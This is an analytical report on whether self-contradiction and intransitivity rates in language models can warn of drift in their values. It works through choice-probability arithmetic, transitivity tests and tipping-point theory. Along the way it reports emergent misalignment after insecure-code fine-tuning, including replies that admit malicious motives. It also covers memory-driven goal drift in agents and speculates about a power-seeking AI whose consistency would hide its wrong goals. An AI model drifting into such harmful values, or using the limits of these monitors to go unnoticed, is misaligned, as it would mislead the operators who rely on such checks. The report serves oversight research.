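# Incoherence and self-contradiction rates as early warning of AI value instability

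## What the measures count and what they are supposed to warn of

A large language model makes a value judgment when it answers a question about what is right, better or preferable. Incoherence is disagreement among a single model's value judgments. For example, a model may call an act acceptable and then call it wrong when somebody rewords the question. Anyone who can question a model can count these disagreements, and the early-warning hypothesis is that the count rises before the model's values change.

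Most models generate text with some randomness, so a model asked the same question ten times may answer "yes" eight times and "no" twice. The chance of each answer is its choice probability. This report uses "values" to mean only a model's choice probabilities on value questions, and leaves open whether models hold values in any deeper sense. A directional value change is a lasting shift in these probabilities towards one side of a question, such as a fall from 80% to 30% "yes" on whether a doctor may withhold a diagnosis.

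### How a released model's values can change

A model that passed its tests at release may behave differently a month later. Providers update models under unchanged names, businesses fine-tune them (train them further on their own material), and some training pipelines feed a model's filtered outputs back into it, as Kaplan points out in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). Continual learning, in which a model keeps training on new data while in service, would make updates continuous instead of occasional. Trainers intend some of these shifts. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked models' stances during post-training, the stage after a model has learned from raw text. In one run, training a small Qwen model towards opposition on abortion raised the weight of opposing answers by 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1. An example of an unintended shift is emergent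 misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code.

A model's choices can also shift while its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same. Many assistants store notes about a user and read them back before answering. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, gave eight models stored notes on traits such as impatience or thrift, then gave them tasks to which the traits were irrelevant. The notes led the models to choose worse settings for their software tools at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral notes. *DRIFTLENS* (2026) reports that remembered user traits have medium to large effects on how models reason about open-ended guidance. When an agent keeps a memory over time, biases can build up in it until the agent's behaviour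 departs from its original instructions, which *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) calls goal drift.

Reflection could also change a model's values. Philosophers, following John Rawls, use the term "reflective equilibrium" for the end point of revising one's principles and one's verdicts on cases until they no longer conflict. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) turns that idea into algorithms for language models. A model that trained on its own reconciled answers might well end up with different values while its incoherence fell, which is a problem for the hypothesis that incoherence gives early warning of value instability.

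An early warning would be useful partly because retesting a model's values can miss a change in them. Asking the model about itself does not help, Kaplan argues, because the same altered parameters produce the self-description, and reading the model's internal activity requires access that outside customers lack. Kaplan fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice, varying the share that was harmful. With step-by-step reasoning on, the model answered much like one trained on correct advice even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful, and the change appeared only at 90%. With reasoning off, the answers shifted steadily as the harmful share rose. An operator who turned reasoning down to save money would therefore see the whole change at once. An earlier signal would be valuable in that case, but reasoning that hides a shift in the answers might also hide a rise in disagreement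 among them.

### Three measures, and an example by hand

Paraphrase disagreement is the share of answer pairs that differ when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) gives the example of asking whether euthanasia is morally acceptable, which should draw the same answer with "in your view" in front of it. The paper computes a distance between whole distributions of answers, which is finer than counting pairs. Telling how much of the disagreement the rewording caused also requires measuring retest disagreement, the share of answer pairs that differ when an unchanged model gets the identical question again.

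A transitivity violation is a cycle in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made 23 models choose between described states of the world, sampled triples of options, and found that the probability of a cycle dropped below 1% in the largest models. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used the same material to build a harder test. They strengthened whatever made A attractive and looked for models that preferred A to B and the improved A to the original A, but preferred B to the improved A. This matters to them because nobody can trust an agent if one of its choices gives no clue to the next.

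A contradiction between related items is a pair of answers that cannot both hold, such as calling an act permissible in one question and wrong in another. This measure depends heavily on judgment, because someone has to decide which answers exclude each other. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, asked models three questions about one scenario within one ethical stance, such as utilitarianism. AI agents and human annotators translated each answer into formal logic, and the researchers compared the three answers pair by pair. Contradiction rates ranged from negligible to 78%, depending on the stance and the scenario. The contrast with cycle rates below 1% is a good reason never to compare levels across measures.

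A small invented test makes the counting concrete. It puts four dilemmas to a model in three wordings each.

| Dilemma | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Clashing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May a parent read a teenager's diary? | yes | no | yes | 2 of 3 |
| May a nurse break a confidence to prevent a theft? | yes | yes | yes | 0 of 3 |
| May a firm dismiss a worker over a private post? | no | no | no | 0 of 3 |
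| May a doctor withhold a diagnosis from a frightened patient? | no | no | yes | 2 of 3 |

Three wordings make three pairs per dilemma, or twelve across the four dilemmas. Four pairs clash, so paraphrase disagreement is 4/12, or 33%. Counting dilemmas with any clash would instead give 2/4, or 50%, from the same answers. With yes-or-no answers and three wordings, a dilemma yields either no clashing pairs or two, so paraphrase disagreement cannot exceed 8/12, or 67%.

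In an example with one triple of options, a model is asked what a town should build. It picks a clinic over a school, a school over a library, and a library over a clinic. These choices form a cycle, so the violation rate is 1/1, or 100%. Changing any one of the three answers would have made the rate zero.

The last items are two pairs of related questions. In the first pair, the model agrees that breaking a promise is always wrong, but also that someone may break a promise to meet for lunch in order to help an injured stranger, which is a contradiction. In the second, it calls euthanasia morally acceptable but opposes legalising it. This doesn't count as a contradiction, because Moore and colleagues allow that moral and legal views can differ. One of the two pairs is contradictory, so the rate is 50%.

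None of these figures shows which answer the model gives. If an update changed all three answers about the nurse from yes to no, paraphrase disagreement would stay at 33%.

### The other "coherence"

Papers on emergent misalignment also report a "coherence" score, but this one measures whether a single response is a meaningful reply. A second language model, the judge, rates the response from 0 to 100. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) follows the common practice of counting a response as coherent if it scores above 50, the score for a confused or rambling reply. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), the judge is told to ignore whether the answer is correct or logical, and a completely incorrect answer can still score 100.

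*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains that a judge looking for harmful content tends to misread garbled answers, so without the cut-off the misalignment rate would rise whenever fluency fell. But a model can pass the cut-off every time and still contradict itself throughout, because each answer can be fluent on its own. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) took a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code and asked it who it was twenty times. Its answers split into five incompatible identities. An evaluator should still use the fluency score to discard garbled answers before counting contradictions.

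### What a rising rate could mean

The best case for expecting disagreement among a model's answers to rise before its values change is that training works in many small steps. A choice probability moving from 90% to 10% has to pass through the middle, where repeated answers disagree most. A test that records only the majority answer shows no change until the probability reaches 50%, but disagreement rises before then. Related questions add to the effect because, if training changes the answer to one of a pair first, the two answers contradict each other until the second changes. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) offers some indirect support. It tested four models on 2,939 dilemmas from an internet advice forum. The less consistently a model judged the unedited dilemma, the more often its verdict flipped after an edit, with correlations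 of 0.37 to 0.71. This support is indirect because the study changed the dilemmas and not the models. Also, an evaluator who tracked the choice probability itself would see it move just as early as the disagreement.

The rise in incoherence may accompany the change in values and simply be part of it. Graham and colleagues chose 175 questions on which neither ambiguity nor indifference could easily excuse conflicting answers, asked each model every question twenty times, and had a judge model sort the replies into incompatible positions. Sixteen commercial models averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question, while the version trained on insecure code averaged about 2.4. The researchers conjecture that the older, harmless tendencies stay active and mix with the new malicious ones, so that one reply admits to bad motives and the next presents them as noble. Incoherence would then be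 a second measure of a change already under way, perhaps useful where the change is hard to measure directly. Since they tested finished models, it is unknown which came first, if either did. General damage may also contribute, because the two most incoherent models had lost 16 and 20 percentage points on school mathematics.

A sceptic will reply that the rate varies even when values are stable. In the study by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, trivial edits flipped 7.5% of verdicts, but the models also disagreed with themselves on 4% to 13% of unedited dilemmas. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) found the same with clinical decisions. Rewording flipped fewer than 9%, which was statistically indistinguishable from a 3% retest baseline. Small tests add more uncertainty. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) used ten pairs of paraphrases, which leaves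 a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points either way, so a rise from no clashes to two would fall within it. Cycles can also appear without any change in values. Mazeika and colleagues fit a random utility model, which adds random noise to each option's score and selects the option with the higher total. When scores are close, the noise will keep producing some cycles. Forced choices add to the problem because a model with no preference still has to name an option. On this reading, an update that brought a few scores closer together, or just a change in the randomness setting, would raise the rate without any important change in the model.

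Or the model may have several stable orderings, with the context selecting one of them. One ordering might rank the clinic first, then the school, then the library, while another ranks the library first, then the clinic, then the school. Neither contains a cycle. But if the question about school and library brings out the first ordering and the question about library and clinic brings out the second, the pooled answers form the cycle in the example above. The data of van Nuenen and Sachdeva fit this explanation rather well. Retelling a dilemma from another point of view flipped 24.3% of verdicts, and 37.9% of the dilemmas kept their verdict under trivial edits but flipped when the viewpoint changed. Noise should flip verdicts about equally often under both kinds of edit. A rise in measured incoherence would then mean that the test had sampled more contexts or that an update had added an ordering,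 and the older orderings could all be intact.

On a contrary view, falling incoherence is the warning sign. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) splits a model's errors into bias, a consistent lean towards a particular wrong result, and variance, the scatter between attempts. Variance produces failures that resemble industrial accidents. An AI that seized power in the service of a wrong goal would need to be consistent, and a model whose answers grow more uniform could be acquiring that consistency. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports "value crystallization", with later and larger Qwen models showing tighter, more rigid value profiles. At the least, a lower rate of incoherence is not reassuring. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), training cut the share of verdicts that flipped with the order of the options from 14.3% to 6.6%, but the model's tendency to side with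 whoever told the story barely changed (45.3% before, 44.0% after).

Researchers dispute whether incoherence falls as models improve. Hägele and colleagues found that scatter made up a larger share of errors the longer models reasoned, so they expect accidents more than steady pursuit of a bad goal. Graham and colleagues reply that most conventional consistency measures show the opposite trend with model size on the same raw data. In tests by Ajayi and colleagues, GPT-5.4 with reasoning off respected the order of worse and better versions of an option in 41.3% of comparisons, and the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini did so in 54.1%. These findings don't rule out the contrary view, which is about a particular model settling on particular bad values. But they do mean that a fall in the incoherence rate needs as much interpretation as a rise.

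### What "precedes" requires

A leading indicator changes before the outcome it is meant to predict, and improves predictions of that outcome beyond what the outcome's own history allows. Incoherence can be a leading indicator of value change only if it rises first. To test this, an evaluator needs to define in advance what counts as a rise and what counts as a value change, then ask the same questions at many points while the model is changing. Testing once before an update and once after can't show which happened first.

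A rise in disagreement must also improve on predictions made from the value scores alone. If a choice probability has fallen from 80% to 70% to 60%, an evaluator can already guess that 50% comes next. Let V(t) be the value score at test t and D(t) the disagreement. Because disagreement doesn't indicate which way the score will move, the sensible target is the size of the next shift, |V(t+1) − V(t)|. The evaluator predicts it from V(t), V(t−1) and earlier scores, then predicts it again with D(t) included. Disagreement is useful as a warning only if the second prediction is better on updates that weren't used to fit either one.

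Finally, the rise should seldom occur without a later change, which is hard to achieve when changes are rare. Suppose 10 of 200 updates alter the model's values. If an alarm goes off before 8 of those 10 and before a tenth of the other 190, 19 of its 27 alarms are false.

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, applied similarly strict rules to a related problem, the loss of accuracy in long conversations. An alarm counted as an early warning only if it went off before the accuracy alarm in the same dialogue, kept the false-alarm rate found in dialogues without a change, and did both across models. No measure met these conditions. Accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within twenty turns, while agreement between repeated answers fell far less and the similarity of the repeated replies rose. The study does not refute the hypothesis about values, because it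 concerns right and wrong answers to bookkeeping questions, its repeated-answer data were complete for only one model, and a single conversation could reveal only very large drops. But Şenol explains the lack of warning by suggesting that a model that settles on a wrong state early can go on answering consistently from it, which still raises doubts about that hypothesis.

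## What the arithmetic of choice predicts

Part of the early-warning hypothesis can be checked without an experiment. A model's choice probabilities are enough to calculate how often its answers will contradict each other, and how that rate changes as the probabilities shift from one side of a question to the other.

### Two answers to one question

Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question with probability p and "no" otherwise. An evaluator asks the question twice, in separate conversations, so that the two answers are independent. The answers differ if they are yes then no, or no then yes, and each of these orders has probability p(1 − p). Retest disagreement, the probability that the two answers differ, is therefore 2p(1 − p).

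| Choice probability of "yes" | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retest disagreement | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Majority answer | no | no | tie | yes | yes |

When the probability p of a "yes" rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the chance that two answers disagree more than doubles, from 0.18 to 0.42, while the majority answer is still "no". But p has tripled, and the evaluator can estimate it from the same answers. Any set of ten answers with three yeses has 3 × 7 = 21 clashing pairs out of 45, so the number of yeses determines the number of clashes. A disagreement rate of 0.42 fits p = 0.3 and p = 0.7 equally well, so for a single question the rate adds no information to p and doesn't show which answer is more common.

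Disagreement rises faster than p at first, going from 0.18 to 0.32 when p goes from 0.1 to 0.2. This makes the change look bigger on a chart, but no easier to detect, because the random error in the estimate grows by nearly the same factor.

The rate also depends on temperature, the setting that controls the randomness in a model's choice of words. For a one-word answer, halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the odds. If p = 0.7, the odds go from 7 to 3 to 49 to 9. This raises p to about 0.84 and lowers disagreement from 0.42 to 0.26. At a temperature of zero, the model gives its most likely answer every time, so disagreement nearly disappears whether p was 0.55 or 0.99.

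### Averages over many questions

Evaluators usually report an average over a set of questions, and the disagreement rate can show changes that leave this average the same. If one question moves from p = 0.1 to 0.3 and another from 0.9 to 0.7, the average stays at 0.5, but mean disagreement rises from 0.18 to 0.42. In general, if the choice probabilities have mean m and variance V across the questions, mean disagreement is 2m(1 − m) − 2V. In the example, m is constant and disagreement rises because the probabilities move towards 0.5, which lowers V from 0.16 to 0.04.

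Opposite moves of this kind do occur. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, estimated how likely a model is to answer each test question correctly across many rewordings. When Qwen3 models switched to step-by-step reasoning, their average accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by only 3 points, but the probability of a correct answer rose on 25% of the questions and fell on 32%. The researchers also found pairs of models with nearly the same average but different consistency. LLaMA-3 8B and LLaMA-3.1 8B differed by less than 0.1 points in mean success on MMLU, yet the older model's chance of answering five out of five wordings of a question correctly was 10 points higher. These results concern factual questions, but the same arithmetic applies to values.

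Beating an average is a low bar, though, because an evaluator who kept the choice probability for each question would see the moves from 0.1 to 0.3 and from 0.9 to 0.7 directly. Together, these moves are a loss of firmness with no net direction. Arithmetic can't determine whether a directional value change tends to follow such a loss.

A directional change can come with falling disagreement. When p goes from 0.5 to 0.9, disagreement drops from 0.50 to 0.18. The rate rises only if p ends up closer to 0.5 than it started, so a model that starts out undecided on a question becomes more consistent when it takes a side. This is a weakness for a warning system, because contested questions on which a model starts out undecided are among those where an operator would most want to know that it had taken a side. A jump from 0.1 to 0.9 between two tests leaves the rate unchanged at 0.18.

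### Separating noise from wording

Paraphrase disagreement can arise because the model answers at random whatever the wording, because it answers consistently for each wording but differently between wordings, or both. The same formula separates the two sources.

Let p_k be the probability of "yes" under wording k, and let E stand for the average over wordings. Retest disagreement is 2E[p_k(1 − p_k)]. Now suppose the evaluator picks a wording at random for each of the two answers, independently. Each answer is "yes" with the average probability m = E[p_k], so the answers differ with probability 2m(1 − m). Since E[p_k²] = m² + Var(p_k), a line of algebra gives

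2m(1 − m) = 2E[p_k(1 − p_k)] + 2Var(p_k).

Disagreement between wordings exceeds retest disagreement by twice the variance of the choice probabilities across wordings. Three invented models, each tested with ten wordings of one question, illustrate this.

| Model | Probability of "yes" | Retest disagreement | Added by wording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 0.7 in all ten wordings | 0.42 | 0 | 0.42 |
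| Mixed | 0.9 in five, 0.5 in five | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Wording-bound | 1 in seven, 0 in three | 0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

An evaluator who collected one answer per wording would get about seven yeses and three noes from each of these models. Telling the models apart requires repeated answers to the same wording. If the evaluator never pairs a wording with itself, as in ordinary counts of paraphrase disagreement, the added part must be multiplied by K/(K − 1), where K is the number of wordings. For three wordings, this factor is 1.5.

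Separating retest disagreement from the disagreement added by wording matters for early warning because training may affect some wordings before others. Suppose a model says "yes" with probability 0.9 under all ten wordings, and an update reduces this to 0.1 under the five that most resemble the new training data. The disagreement added by wording rises from 0 to 0.32, then returns to 0 if later updates lower the other five wordings to 0.1 as well. Retest disagreement stays at 0.18 before and after these updates, so an evaluator who only repeated identical questions would miss the change. However, by the time the wording effect peaks, the average probability of "yes" has already fallen from 0.9 to 0.5.

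Faghih and colleagues measured the split, again for correctness, by giving four models seven wordings of each question and taking five answers to each wording. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, Qwen-3 8B disagreed with itself in 6.6% of pairs of answers to the same wording and 17.2% of pairs to different wordings. By the formula, this gap of 10.6 points means that the probability of a correct answer to a typical question varied across wordings by roughly 0.2 around its average. Different wordings produced significantly more disagreement in 11 of 12 combinations of model and test. In the other combination, the model got only about 1% of the questions right, which left almost no room for disagreement of either kind.

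Some researchers measure the effect of wording at a temperature of zero to exclude sampling noise. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) does this with 30 prompt variants of each survey question and estimates sampling noise separately from ten random seeds. This design is sensible for answers on a numerical scale, but it distorts the results for yes-or-no questions because a temperature of zero turns every p_k into 0 or 1. Two wordings with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 will then always disagree, while two with 0.95 and 0.55 never will. If the evaluator keeps the randomness but takes too few answers per wording, some sampling noise remains in the estimate of the wording effect. *Brittlebench* (2026) therefore treats its figure for prompt sensitivity as an upper bound.

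The same subtraction works for contradictions between related items. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether a model's probability estimates satisfy the law of total probability, and asks some of the questions in three wordings. The mismatch may vary around zero across the wordings or stay on the same side of zero in all three. Once the results are averaged across wordings and corrected for the remaining noise, a noisy but coherent model scores about zero. A tracker of moral contradictions could likewise count only those that persist across rewordings.

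### Why close choices produce cycles

A model choosing between pairs of three options picks A over B with probability a, B over C with probability b, and A over C with probability c. If its answers are independent, it picks A over B, B over C and C over A with probability ab(1 − c), and makes the three opposite choices with probability (1 − a)(1 − b)c. These are the only two cycles, so the rate of transitivity violations is the sum of their probabilities.

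If a model chose between each pair of three options by a fair coin toss, its choices would be cyclic 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. Biologists use this as the chance baseline when they test animals. *Female mate choice in convict cichlids is transitive*, for instance, compares the choices females make among three males with this baseline. A language model with a rate of 20% is therefore close to chance.

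Suppose a model with a firm ranking chooses A over B with probability 0.9, B over C with probability 0.9, and A over C with probability 0.95. Its rate of circular choices is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.95, or 5%. If those probabilities weaken to 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7, the rate becomes 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.7, or 22%. The rate has more than quadrupled, but the ranking is still A, then B, then C. The weakening might be the first stage of a reversal, or it might be permanent and go no further. A completed reversal can also leave the rate where it started. If the model comes to prefer C to B to A just as firmly, the probabilities become 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05, and the rate is 5% again.

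A low rate of cycles is weak evidence of a fixed ranking. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) analysed procedures that choose among three alternatives partly at random, and found that they produce transitive choices with fairly high probability. A decision maker that shows few cycles may therefore have no stable preferences, rather than stable ones that it occasionally misapplies.

### Weak and strong stochastic transitivity

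The psychologist Amos Tversky observed in 1969 that people who face the same choice repeatedly don't always choose alike, and concluded that preference needs to be defined in terms of probabilities. The simplest such definition is weak stochastic transitivity. If a model picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it must pick A over C at least half the time. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) explain in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* that this holds exactly when each option can be given a score such that the model picks the higher-scoring option at least half the time.

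Strong stochastic transitivity is a stricter rule under which, given the same two conditions, the probability of choosing A over C must be at least as high as the larger of the other two probabilities. It follows from the random utility model if the noise is independent and of the same kind for every option, because the gap in score between A and C is at least as wide as the gap between A and B or between B and C, and a wider gap makes the choice more reliable. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, use the rule to test whether noise around a single ranking could explain a model's cycles. In nearly all their tests of seven language models, it could not.

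A different condition applies to a model that has several rankings and picks one at random for each answer. Within any single ranking, if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C. Averaging over the rankings gives the triangle inequality, 0 ≤ P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1. With five or fewer options, a mixture of rankings could have produced the choice probabilities if and only if this inequality holds for every choice of A, B and C.

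| P(A over B) | P(B over C) | P(A over C) | Cycle rate | Weak | Strong | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 5% | holds | holds | possible |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 22% | holds | holds | possible |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 33% | holds | fails | impossible |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 28% | fails | fails | possible |

The rise from 5% to 22% in the top two rows would set off an alarm based on cycles, yet both rows satisfy all three conditions. The bottom row, an example from Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, has no single ranking, but a mixture of transitive rankings can produce it. This is why Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of preferences*, argue that a violation of weak stochastic transitivity does not show that anyone's preferences are intransitive. When they tested for mixtures, they found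 that data from many experiments designed to provoke intransitive choice were consistent with transitive preferences.

A high cycle rate can still rule out some explanations. If answers are independent, the rate for any triple is at most 25% under strong stochastic transitivity, a third under a mixture of rankings, and a half under weak stochastic transitivity. A rate of 40% on one triple, in a large enough sample, would therefore rule out both simple noise and a mixture. A rate below 25% alone rules out none of the three.

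A rise in cycles can easily mislead, as a study of brain injury shows. Earlier researchers had found that people with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe, an area that helps to assess value, make more cyclic choices than healthy people, which suggested that their preferences were irrational. Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, found the same excess, with cycles in 9.93% of triples compared with 5.71% for healthy people. They also had participants choose 15 times between each pair of five artworks, five chocolate brands and five gambles. There was no significant violation of the triangle inequalities in 39 tests on the 13 people with this damage. The injury had made their preferences more changeable, which a separate model of choices and response times confirmed. These results don't prove that there were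 no violations, but the test was fairly strict, since only about 5% of all possible patterns of choice probabilities would pass it.

Applying these tests to a language model takes many more answers than counting cycles does. With repeated sampling, an evaluator needs about 200 answers per pair before the difference between choice probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7 exceeds twice its standard error. Seven options make 21 pairs, so one test would take about 4,200 answers. Wasson and colleagues avoided repeated sampling by reading the model's probabilities for its first word directly, which works only if the provider discloses them and reasoning is switched off. They also added a stricter test, in which the model must follow one ranking with a probability of at least 0.9 on every pair. DeepSeek V3.2 had a single ranking in 9 of 12 sets of moral choices but met the 0.9 standard in none. When a model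 follows its ranking this inconsistently, its sampled answers will contain many cycles even if the model hasn't changed.

### A habit of saying yes

Contradictions between related items can rise because of acquiescence, survey researchers' term for a tendency to agree with any statement regardless of its content. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites an estimate that the effect is around 10% in people.

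Suppose an evaluator asks a model whether it is permissible for a parent to read a teenager's diary, and separately whether it is wrong. Answering yes to both or no to both is a contradiction. On each question, independently, the model ignores what was asked and says yes out of habit with probability h. Otherwise, it judges the act permissible with probability p = 0.9 and answers accordingly. The contradiction rate is then h + (1 − h)² × 2p(1 − p).

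| Habit h | Yes to "permissible" | Yes to "wrong" | Contradictions | Average of the two yes rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| 0.4 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.70 |

Contradictions rise from 18% to 46% while p stays at 0.9. An evaluator who used only the "wrong" version would also record what looks like a large change in values, with condemnation rising from 10% to 46%. An evaluator who used only the "permissible" version would record a slight fall in condemnation.

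Asking both versions makes it possible to calculate h and p separately. The average of the two yes rates is (1 + h)/2, whatever p is. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) uses a similar index of forward-worded and reverse-worded survey items to measure acquiescence in current models. The difference between the two yes rates is (1 − h)(2p − 1). In the bottom row, the average is 0.70, so h is 0.4. The difference is 0.48, and dividing it by 0.6 gives 2p − 1 = 0.8, so p is 0.9. Reporting h alongside the contradiction rate can therefore help readers distinguish a new answering habit from a new disagreement about diaries.

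Language models do tend to favour yes or no regardless of the question, but which answer they favour is disputed. Braun put 3,394 English questions about legal texts to five models in several forms. Compared with a neutral choice between two labels, yes-or-no questions drew 31% to 203% more answers equivalent to the second label, and he concluded that the models lean towards "no" whatever it means. His counts can also be read as a lean towards yes. If a model answered consistently, its yeses to "do you agree that…" and its yeses to "do you disagree that…" would add up to 3,394. For Llama-3.1-8B they add up to 4,283, so at least 889 questions, or 26%, drew a yes to both. By this count, four of the five models say yes too often, and GPT-4o is almost even. The result depends on the baseline, and the models date from 2024 and January 2025. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over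 Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some models lean strongly towards yes and others strongly towards no. A habit of saying no raises contradictions by the same formula, so switching to a different model could move the rate in either direction.

Choices between pairs have an equivalent problem, because a model may pick whichever option comes first. If an evaluator lists the pairs as A or B, B or C, and C or A, a model that always picks the first option produces a cycle. If the last pair is A or C instead, the same model produces no cycle. Evaluators can detect this bias by presenting each pair in both orders, as Wasson and colleagues did.

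## Early-warning theory and its record in other fields

A model's choice probabilities determine how often its answers contradict each other, but not whether its preferences tend to weaken before they reverse. Climate scientists and ecologists use a theory that does predict warning signs before some shifts. As some systems approach a tipping point, a threshold beyond which they change abruptly to another state, they recover more slowly from small disturbances. This critical slowing down makes fluctuations larger and longer-lasting, while the average level may still look normal.

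### Slower recovery and larger fluctuations

Let x be the distance of some quantity from its resting level. If random disturbances push it away and a steady force pulls it back, the simplest equation for it is

dx = −λx dt + σ dW.

In a short interval dt, the pull reduces the distance by λx dt, and σ dW adds a random push whose typical size depends on σ. The number λ is the recovery rate. Without noise, a disturbance shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt), so a larger λ means a faster recovery.

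In each short interval dt, noise adds σ² dt to the variance of x and the pull toward equilibrium removes 2λ dt times the variance, so the variance settles at σ²/(2λ), where the two effects balance. The autocorrelation between x now and x one time unit later is e^(−λ), because on average that fraction of the current distance from equilibrium remains.

| Recovery rate λ | Time to halve a disturbance | Variance | Autocorrelation over one time unit |
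|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.5σ² | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 1.39 | σ² | 0.61 |
| 0.25 | 2.77 | 2σ² | 0.78 |

When λ falls from 1 to 0.25, the variance quadruples and the autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.78, although the resting level stays the same. Doubling σ also quadruples the variance but doesn't change the autocorrelation, so higher variance alone may only mean stronger disturbances.

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions*, explain why λ falls near a threshold. Their example has a stable resting point and an unstable one, like the bottom of a valley and the top of the ridge beside it. As outside conditions slowly change, the two points move together, the ground between them flattens, and λ approaches zero. At the threshold both points vanish, and the system moves to another stable state. As a possible real case, they describe a rise in the variance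 and autocorrelation of temperature and salinity in the subpolar North Atlantic between 1900 and 2020. This rise may mean that the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm water north, is nearing such a threshold.

Detecting the change takes many closely spaced measurements. An observer would need roughly 30 at each recovery rate before the difference between autocorrelations of 0.37 and 0.78 was twice its standard error. With measurements ten time units apart, the autocorrelations would be about 0 and 0.08, so the slowing would hardly show.

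For a language model, x could be the distance of a choice probability from its usual level at successive checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters saved during training. The random order of the training examples would disturb x, and the training data as a whole might pull it back toward zero. A released model with fixed parameters has no recovery rate in this sense. Its answers in separate conversations are independent, so their autocorrelation is zero however often they disagree.

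### Changes that give no warning

The theory predicts slowing only if conditions change gradually and the resting state itself loses stability. Many abrupt changes happen in other ways.

A strong enough run of random pushes can carry a ball over the ridge between two valleys, even if neither valley changes shape. Chekroun and Lucarini (2026), in *Ruelle-Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems*, call this noise-induced tipping. Its likelihood depends on how stable the present state is, but that state need not be about to disappear. A jump between two stable states can also happen after the second has slowly become more favourable. Water, for example, can stay liquid below its freezing point until a crystal forms, then freeze quickly. The old state remains stable against small disturbances until the jump, so its recovery rate need not fall beforehand.

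Fast forcing is another exception. Fang and colleagues use a simple climate model in which conditions change from the same start to the same end at different speeds. The climate keeps up with its moving resting point at a speed of 0.16 on the model's scale, but at 0.18 it falls behind and tips. The equation for critical slowing down then no longer applies, because it assumes that the system stays close to that point.

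The clearest case is when one model replaces another under the same name. The parameters don't change gradually from one set to the other, so there is no transition during which anything could slow down. The nearest equivalent in Chekroun and Lucarini's list is shock-induced tipping, in which a single disturbance sends a system from one stable state to another. An evaluator could measure fluctuations in the old model's answers for a year and learn nothing from them about its successor. Fine-tuning lies between gradual change and replacement, and some of the changes it causes are abrupt.

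The usual signs can also appear when stability hasn't changed. Chekroun and Lucarini analyse a system of two variables whose recovery rates stay exactly constant. As disturbances to one variable feed more strongly into the other, the variance rises a thousandfold and the autocorrelation reaches 0.9997. These readings look more alarming than those from a real approach to a threshold. Chekroun and Lucarini conclude that a warning depends on what is slowing down, which quantity an observer measures, and the direction in which changing conditions push the system. This is a problem for the hypothesis about values, because evaluators chose disagreement rates for being easy to count, and nobody has shown that these rates measure whatever slows down in a language model.

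Flickering is a warning sign that doesn't depend on slowing. A noisy system flickers when it switches back and forth between two stable states before settling in the new one. Fang and colleagues list flickering among the signs that may help where critical slowing down fails. It resembles the hypothesis about values more closely than anything else in the theory, because a model that flickered during training would give conflicting answers from one checkpoint to the next. But a flickering system has already been in its new state, so an evaluator who looked at the answers themselves would find the new values in some of them.

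### Scatter between wordings and variance over time

Critical slowing down concerns how one quantity fluctuates over time, while paraphrase disagreement depends on how choice probabilities differ across wordings at one moment. The two need not be related, just as ten rooms can have ten different temperatures while each room's temperature stays steady.

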